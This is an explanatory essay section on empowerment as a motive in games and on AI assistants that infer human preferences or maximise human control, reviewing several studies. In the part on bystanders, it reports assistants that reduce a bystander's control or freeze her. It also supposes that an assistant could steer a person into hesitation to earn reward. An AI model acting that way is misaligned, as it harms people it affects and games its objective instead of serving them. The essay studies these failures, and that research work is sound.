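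Learning progress is also loosely defined. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that the theory doesn't specify one formula and that several mechanisms could count as progress-based. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for measuring the size of a change in performance and ignoring its direction. Suppose a player's accuracy falls from 80% to 50% because the game has changed. An ordinary measure would put her progress at −30 points, which would give her a reason to leave. Their measure would put it at 30, which would give her a reason to stay and find out what happened. They say researchers need new experiments to tell such versions apart. Researchers who test empowerment against "learning progress" therefore have to specify which version they mean.

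Challenge is another rival explanation. Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014), in *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search*, tested 52 people on short games in which dots moved across a screen and the player pressed the space bar as each one crossed a line. Faster dots made the game harder, and players could choose any speed for each game. They had to play at least 70 games over at least 20 minutes, and they knew their pay didn't depend on their choices or performance.

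One group of players chose from seven games and another from 64. A third group also had 64 speeds, but could ask for a new sequence of dots at any speed. In all three groups, players tended to start with easier games and move to harder ones, and their accuracy fell as the session went on. Most tried even the hardest games, including ones so fast that players hit only about 10% of the dots. Players also repeated games, especially harder ones, much more often than expected by chance. Those who could ask for new sequences chose faster games, averaging 29.5 degrees of visual angle per second compared with 25.6 for those who couldn't.

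These choices are hard to explain by a wish for a high score, because the slow games gave the best results. A wish for immediate control is just as poor an explanation, since a player who can't time her key presses has little influence over whether she hits a dot. Baranes and colleagues think the players wanted to know the full range of games and become good at them. Better skills would bring more control later, so a player who wanted control in the long run might also practise hard games. But she would gain little from trying games she couldn't hope to master, beyond learning that they were impossible.

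The menu's layout may explain part of the move toward faster games. In the versions with 64 games, the speeds ran from slow at the top left of the menu to fast at the bottom right, so players who worked through it in reading order would also have moved from easy to hard. The seven games were in random positions, however, and players still chose faster ones as the session went on, although the increase was much smaller.

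Players may also set their own goals. Some of the children who played Crafter named things they wanted to make or collect. As in *Little Alchemy 2*, a player with a particular goal, such as building a castle, may gain a lot of control along the way and so appear to want control for its own sake. Such goals are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because a researcher who can invent private goals after the fact can explain any behaviour. Researchers therefore need independent evidence of the goal, such as what the player said before she started.

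### A fair contest between models

A test of empowerment needs at least a far-sighted model of reward, which adds up the points a player can expect over the rest of the game, not just on the next move. The model must also include her beliefs about what lies ahead, and these can make it too flexible. If the researcher can assume any beliefs that fit her choices, points can explain every choice at door B. To prevent this, the researcher can tell players what the rooms contain, ask them what they expect, or calculate what they would have learned from earlier games.

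The researcher then has to test the models on choices that weren't used to fit them. For the two doors, this means changing the situation. If the researcher only fitted the models to half of the games and predicted the other half, every explanation of the 70% would predict another 70%. The table shows what three models predict if the number of rooms behind door B changes. All three have a sensitivity of 1 and fit the original choices exactly.

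| Rooms behind door B | Bonus of 1.42 points per bit | 2.85 further points in every case | Best prize in the rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 70% | 45% |
| 2 | 36% | 70% | 59% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 8 | 91% | 70% | 76% |

In the last column, each room holds a random prize of between 0 and 3.56 points, and the player expects to see all the prizes before she picks one. The best of four such prizes averages 2.85 points. This player cares only about points, but she still takes door B more often when it offers more rooms. Finding that people prefer more options therefore wouldn't show whether they seek control or points. Researchers would need to look at how steeply the preference rises, and a steep rise would favour control only if they had good reason to assume that the rooms hold prizes of this kind.

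Before drawing conclusions, the researcher should also test the analysis on artificial players programmed with different motives. She runs the analysis on their choices and counts how often it identifies the correct motive. This test is called model recovery.

Suppose she records 20 choices per player with eight rooms behind door B, and attributes each player's choices to whichever model makes them more likely. She would mistake about 26% of the prize-seekers for control-seekers, and about 11% of the control-seekers for prize-seekers. With 100 choices per player, she would misclassify fewer than one in twenty of either kind. But the analysis only compares the models she has thought of, so it will assign a real player with some other motive to one of the available groups anyway.

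In tests with artificial players, the measures used in the *Little Alchemy 2* and Crafter studies didn't always reveal what the players were pursuing. Any claim about human motives warrants caution if its method hasn't passed this kind of test.

### A test that could separate the accounts

The two-door game needs a few changes to become a good experiment. The player should first explore every room until she knows what each contains, so that she has nothing left to learn. No room should hold points, and she should know that. Door A currently ends the game, which gives anyone who enjoys playing a reason to avoid it, so she should instead get exactly one more move after either door before the game ends. Every button behind door A should lead to the same room, while each button behind door B should lead to a different one.

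The fixed end matters because it limits what the player can hope to gain. Cao and colleagues prove that a fixed horizon can be enough to identify rewards up to a constant. Their proof assumes that the rewards don't change over time, that the researcher knows what the final state is worth, and that the player can reach every state and has sufficiently varied routes. On the last move, only the immediate reward can influence her, so her final choices reveal which immediate rewards she prefers. Her earlier choices then show how much she values what comes later.

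However, the game shouldn't end as soon as she opens the door. With no moves left, she would have no influence in the hall, so even a player who loved control would have no reason to prefer the hall. One more move lets her use her control without gaining points.

The researcher can now vary control and the other attractions separately. In the table, door A still pays two points more than door B, and every player has a sensitivity of 1. The points-seeker looks ahead to the end of the game. The control-seeker values each bit at 1.42 points. The last player doesn't care about control but values her favourite room, which is behind door B, at 2.85 points.

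| Behind door B | Points-seeker takes B | Control-seeker takes B | Player with a favourite room takes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, and the player picks | 12% | 70% | 70% |
| Eight rooms, and the player picks | 12% | 91% | 70% |
| Four rooms, and the computer picks at random | 12% | 12% | 22% |
| The three rooms that aren't her favourite | 12% | 56% | 12% |
| Only her favourite room | 12% | 12% | 70% |

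The row with eight rooms separates all three players, but only because the table fixes how strong each motive is. A control-seeker who valued each bit at 0.95 points would take B 70% of the time in that row, the same as the player with a favourite room, so the researcher needs to look at the full pattern of choices. When the computer picks, the player sees the same variety of rooms but doesn't control which one she gets, so a taste for variety would keep her choosing B while a taste for control would not. Varying the difference in points would add another check. If both doors gave the same points, the points-seeker should split her choices evenly, while the control-seeker should take B about 95% of the time. If A gave four more points than B, the control-seeker should take B only 24% of the time.

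The casino experiment with coloured tokens comes closest to this design. Repeating it with values that never change would be an inexpensive place to start.

A game without surprises, prizes or anything to build makes for an experiment that is easy to interpret, but it may barely count as a game. If people showed no interest in control there, they might still care about it in Minecraft, where they can use it. Researchers could add back one feature at a time, such as new rooms or a long building project, and see when the preference for control appears.

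## Modelling human preferences in AI systems

An AI system that learns what people want by watching them usually can't lock rooms or change payoffs to test its inferences. Its designers also decide in advance which motives it can consider. If people value control but the designers allowed only for points, the system will misinterpret their behaviour. Some researchers avoid this problem by building assistants that increase a person's control without inferring their goals. Such an assistant can work well even if people don't value control for its own sake.

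### Two ways to misread a player

Much of the work on reward inference assumes that people are noisily rational. This is the softmax model from the two-door example, extended to any number of actions:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the total value a person expects if she takes action a in state s, and β is again her sensitivity.

Suppose a player in a wood-chopping game can chop a tree, make a pickaxe or stand still. Chopping leads to 2 points, the pickaxe to 1 and standing still to none. The pickaxe also gives her more control, which is worth a further 1.5 points to her. Her sensitivity is 2.

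| | Chop | Make a pickaxe | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to her, including control | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| How often she does it | 27% | 73% | 0.5% |
| What a points-only system predicts | 47% | 32% | 21% |

A system that assumes she wants only points has to treat her preference for the pickaxe as error. It fits her choices best with a sensitivity of about 0.4, which makes her look careless. It then predicts other mistakes too, such as standing still about forty times as often as she does. An assistant using this model might ignore her when she walks to the workbench, because her actions seem to reveal little about what she wants.

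A more flexible system could assign a value to the pickaxe itself. If it had the right estimate of her sensitivity, it would estimate that she values making a pickaxe at 2.5 points and predict that she makes a second one 73% of the time. But she would make a second one only 12% of the time, because it gives her no new options. The system would have inferred a goal she doesn't have, and an assistant that relied on it might keep bringing her pickaxes.

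In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) warn that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do direct harm. They add that people may not know their own goals, or may change them, so a system can misread other things besides people's desire for control.

### Adding control to the model

The obvious repair is to include control among the things a person may value:

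P(a | s) ∝ exp(β [Q(s, a) + w C(s, a)]).

Here Q counts only points, C is the empowerment that the action leads to, in bits, and w is how many points a bit is worth to the player. Suppose the pickaxe adds one bit. The system can work out β and w from the player's choices. She chops about 55 times as often as she stands still, and the logarithm of 55 is about 4. Since the two actions differ by two points, β is 2. She makes the pickaxe about 2.7 times as often as she chops, which gives a w of 1.5.

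This works only because the model rules out other explanations. If she might also value the pickaxe itself at v points, her choices show only that v + w = 1.5, the same ambiguity as with the two doors. A second pickaxe would help resolve it, because it leaves v unchanged but adds no control.

The estimate of w also depends on the horizon and the perceptions that the designers assume when they calculate C. Rare actions can make the estimate of β unreliable. In 200 recorded choices, this player would stand still about once. If she did so twice by chance, the estimate of β would drop from 2 to about 1.6.

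### Assistants that don't infer goals

An assistant may not need to know a person's goal if it can increase her ability to do whatever she chooses. Du and colleagues developed this idea in *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment". In one of their illustrations, a robot calculates that a person would have more empowerment with two more doors open, so it can help by opening them without knowing which room she wants to enter.

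Du and colleagues simulate random actions by the person being assisted and measure how widely the end states vary. They believed their method was the first to use empowerment successfully to assist real people. But random actions rarely achieve anything that takes several deliberate steps, such as cooking a meal, so the method can easily miss the options that matter most.

Myers and colleagues instead use the person's actual behaviour. Their assistant tries to maximise what they call effective empowerment, a version of realised empowerment that looks many steps ahead:

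expected sum over t of γᵗ × I(person's action at t; later state | state at t).

Here γ is the discount factor. Neural networks estimate the mutual information by learning to predict later states with and without the person's latest action as input. The assistant receives a reward when including the action improves the prediction. For example, if a finished soup is 80% likely given that the person has just added an onion, but only 20% likely when the action is unknown, the reward for that outcome is log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 2 bits.

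The researchers first tested the assistant in a gridworld, where a simulated person walked to a goal and the assistant could move blocks out of the way. With two blocks, the assistant ended up about as helpful as AvE but took longer to learn. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Two other baselines, which inferred the person's goal or reward, also failed on all but the easiest version.

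The second test used *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. The simulated person cooked by imitating human play, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. These are the average rewards:

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
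| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new assistant outperformed the baselines in all three kitchens, but the baselines were weak. Reward inference did no better than random movement in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The new assistant improved the reward by 21% to 40% over random movement, partly by following the person's lead. In Coordination Ring, it waited for her to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a second pot was nearly full.

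Myers and colleagues also prove that greater effective empowerment raises a lower bound on the average reward people obtain, assuming that people are noisily rational, can eventually reach every state, and have goals spread evenly over all the states. The last assumption is doubtful for the same reason as in Turner and colleagues' theorem on power-seeking, because people care about some outcomes far more than others.

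These results support empowerment as a goal for assistants, and would do so even if every player cared only about points. They don't show that empowerment drives people. The simulated cook only copied human moves, so it had no wish for control, yet it earned more points when its moves had more effect.

### Writing the obvious code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. The assistant tries to write the predictable parts and then stop, so the programmer makes the next real decision.

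To create training examples, the researchers cut a program at a random point and use a language model to estimate how likely each of the following words is. They keep the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The combined probability is 0.84 after three words and 0.34 after four. With a threshold of 0.80, about what they used in their simulations, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

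Empowerment is linked to predictability because a word's influence on the rest of the program can't exceed the uncertainty about that word. If everyone can guess the next word, the programmer exercises little control by typing it. But a word can be hard to guess without giving the programmer much control. A variable's name, for example, may be unpredictable and make no difference to what the program does, so the assistant may stop at choices that hardly matter.

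The researchers tested three assistants on 554 programming problems, with the language model Gemma-3-27B-it playing the programmer. The baselines included untrained models, some with a cap on suggestion length, and models trained on continuations of fixed or random length. The empowerment method raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over one of the trained baselines. But Gemma had also written the programs used for training, so the assistants learned to predict the same model they later helped.

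A study with 18 people is more informative. Each person worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. The baseline was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per suggestion.

| | Empowerment assistant | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
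| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Most people preferred the empowerment assistant, although they rejected more than nine in ten of its suggestions. It made fewer and shorter suggestions, so people may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. A baseline with the same number and length of suggestions would have tested this. The threshold was much looser than in the simulations, at about 0.06 instead of 0.80, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer that version. The results cover what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but don't show whether they solved more problems.

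### Options that a person doesn't want

More options aren't always better. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer holidays to choose from, but no one would want an assistant to obstruct them for that reason. Players make similar commitments in games, as when someone spends all her gold on a monument because she wants it.

Measuring control under a person's own behaviour helps to some extent, because options she never uses count for little. But it creates a new problem: a person who knows exactly what she wants, like the expert who always plays the best move, has no effective empowerment whatever the assistant does. The assistant then gets no reward for helping her at that moment, and could get more by leading her into situations where she hesitates between several moves.

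### More control for one person, less for another

Most of these experiments involve one person and one assistant. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander whom the assistant was not instructed to help. In their five-by-five gridworlds, a user and a bystander walked to goals that kept reappearing in new places, and boxes could block their way. The assistant learned either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach the goal it inferred.

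The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant could do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
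| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Both kinds of assistant often harmed the bystander. Goal-inference assistants did so more often in every row, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last two. Any loss of empowerment counted as harm, however small, so these rates don't show how much control the bystanders lost.

Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would never help the user. In another, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal. It did so when raising the user's empowerment but not when inferring the user's goal, so goal inference wasn't worse in every case.

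The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects on the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze her to remove it. The other assistant calculated the user's future options assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

In a preliminary test, the researchers trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts in which helping only the user had reduced the bystander's control. The new objective significantly increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them, but the user earned less. Someone also has to decide how much weight to give each person, because this can't be determined mathematically.

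### Help that takes over the game

An assistant can also do so much that the player has nothing left to do. *What Can I Do for You* (Zhang, Zhao and Simeone, 2026) tested this in a virtual-reality puzzle for the Apple Vision Pro. Players opened a door by pushing five coloured stones onto matching circles. An AI companion, running on an April 2024 version of GPT-4, could also walk to the stones and push them.

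Each of the 24 participants played in four ways, in an order that varied between groups. They rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 20 and completed a questionnaire about their experience, including enjoyment, challenge and autonomy. In interviews afterwards, they chose their favourite of the four.

| Who does what | Workload | Experience | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player works alone | 7.2 | 5.5 | 3 people |
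| The player gives the companion orders | 5.6 | 6.2 | 10 people |
| They agree on a plan and carry it out together | 5.1 | 5.9 | 11 people |
| The companion does everything | 3.7 | 2.6 | Nobody |

When the companion did everything, players did the least work and had by far the worst experience. One said it was "more like an experience or guidance than a game". An assistant that aimed only to open the door with as little player effort as possible would choose this kind of help.

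An assistant that protected the player's influence over the stones would leave her something to do. But the study doesn't show that empowerment explains the ratings, because the researchers didn't measure it. The companion also stopped talking with the player when it took over, so part of the drop in ratings may come from losing company. Testing a companion that kept chatting while doing all the work would separate the effect of losing company from the effect of the takeover itself.

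Players also do not want to do everything themselves. One participant wished for a companion to take over the repetitive daily tasks in the role-playing game *Genshin Impact*. So although an assistant can avoid guessing which door a player wants to open, it still has to learn some of her preferences, such as which parts of the game she enjoys and whether she wants to push the stones herself.

### Language models as stand-ins for players

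Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models instead, as Ellis and colleagues did with Gemma. This is reasonable only if the models make choices as people do. Pan and colleagues tested whether they do in *Little Alchemy 2*, using the human logs described earlier for comparison. They presented the study at NeurIPS 2025, but the models are older: GPT-4o from August 2024, o1 from December 2024, two sizes of Llama 3.1 from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025.

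On each turn, a model received the rules, its inventory and a record of its previous attempts, and named two elements to combine. GPT-4o and the Llama models found fewer elements than people did. DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance, and o1 exceeded it. The weaker models mainly chose elements they had rarely used, while people balanced this with seeking empowerment.

The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words and works like the inverse of the sensitivity β. At higher temperatures, the models repeated fewer failed combinations but tried more new ones that also failed, so they still didn't play like people. Prompts that gave GPT-4o an explicit strategy didn't significantly help either.

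Pan and colleagues suggest that the weaker models "think too fast". In the larger Llama model, which processes text in a series of layers, the signals most closely related to its choice and to uncertainty peaked in layers 1 and 2, while the signal for empowerment didn't peak until layer 72. The model may therefore settle on a choice before it has taken empowerment into account. However, these correlations don't show what caused the choice, and the researchers acknowledge that the underlying cause is still unclear.

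The high scores are also hard to interpret, because people had been discussing the game online for years before these models appeared. Some of the recipes may have been in the training data, so a model could do well by using memorized recipes. *Tiny Pixels*, with its nonsense names, or a newly written set of recipes would be a better test of exploration.

There seem to be no comparable results for models released in 2026. Newer models may well find more elements, but that alone wouldn't make them good substitutes for people. DeepSeek-R1, for example, nearly matched the human total but tried more new combinations that failed. To check whether a model is a good substitute, researchers need to compare its individual choices with people's, including how much weight it gives to uncertainty, empowerment and likely success. Otherwise, a system that learns preferences from simulated players may learn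 how a language model chooses rather than what people prefer.

### What players were told and paid

Recordings of real people can also mislead a system if someone told those people what to aim for or paid them to do it. Suppose someone now pays the wood-chopping player each time she chops, and each payment is worth two extra points to her. She still values the control from the pickaxe at 1.5 points, but now chops 95% of the time. A system that had no information about the payments would estimate her sensitivity at 4 instead of 2, and the value of the control to her at only 0.25 points.

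If the designers knew about the payment, they could include it in the model and in principle recover the right values. They would need far more data, though, because she would now stand still only about once in 3,000 choices. An instruction such as "collect as much wood as you can" is harder to correct for, since no one knows how many points obedience is worth to her.

A system that learned from the Atari, Treechop or *Tiny Alchemy* recordings might mistake the researchers' goals for the players' own.

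Payment may also change what people enjoy. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1973 experiment by Lepper and colleagues with preschool children who already liked drawing. Some children expected a reward and received it, some received one as a surprise, and others got nothing. Once the rewards had stopped, the children who had expected one spent less of their free time drawing than the others. If the same happens in games, how people play after payment stops may not show how they would have played if they had never been paid.

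Santy and colleagues argue that AI developers should rely less on pay and detailed instructions to collect human data, and more on activities that people would choose anyway. They see games as a promising source, since most people play for enjoyment and games can record complex decisions. Their position paper presents no new data, and they acknowledge that such recordings would over-represent people who like a particular game.

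If a company profits from these recordings, it also seems unfair to give the players nothing. Santy and colleagues suggest recognising contributors afterwards without promising anything in advance, like the surprise reward in the drawing experiment. But players who have had one reward may expect another.
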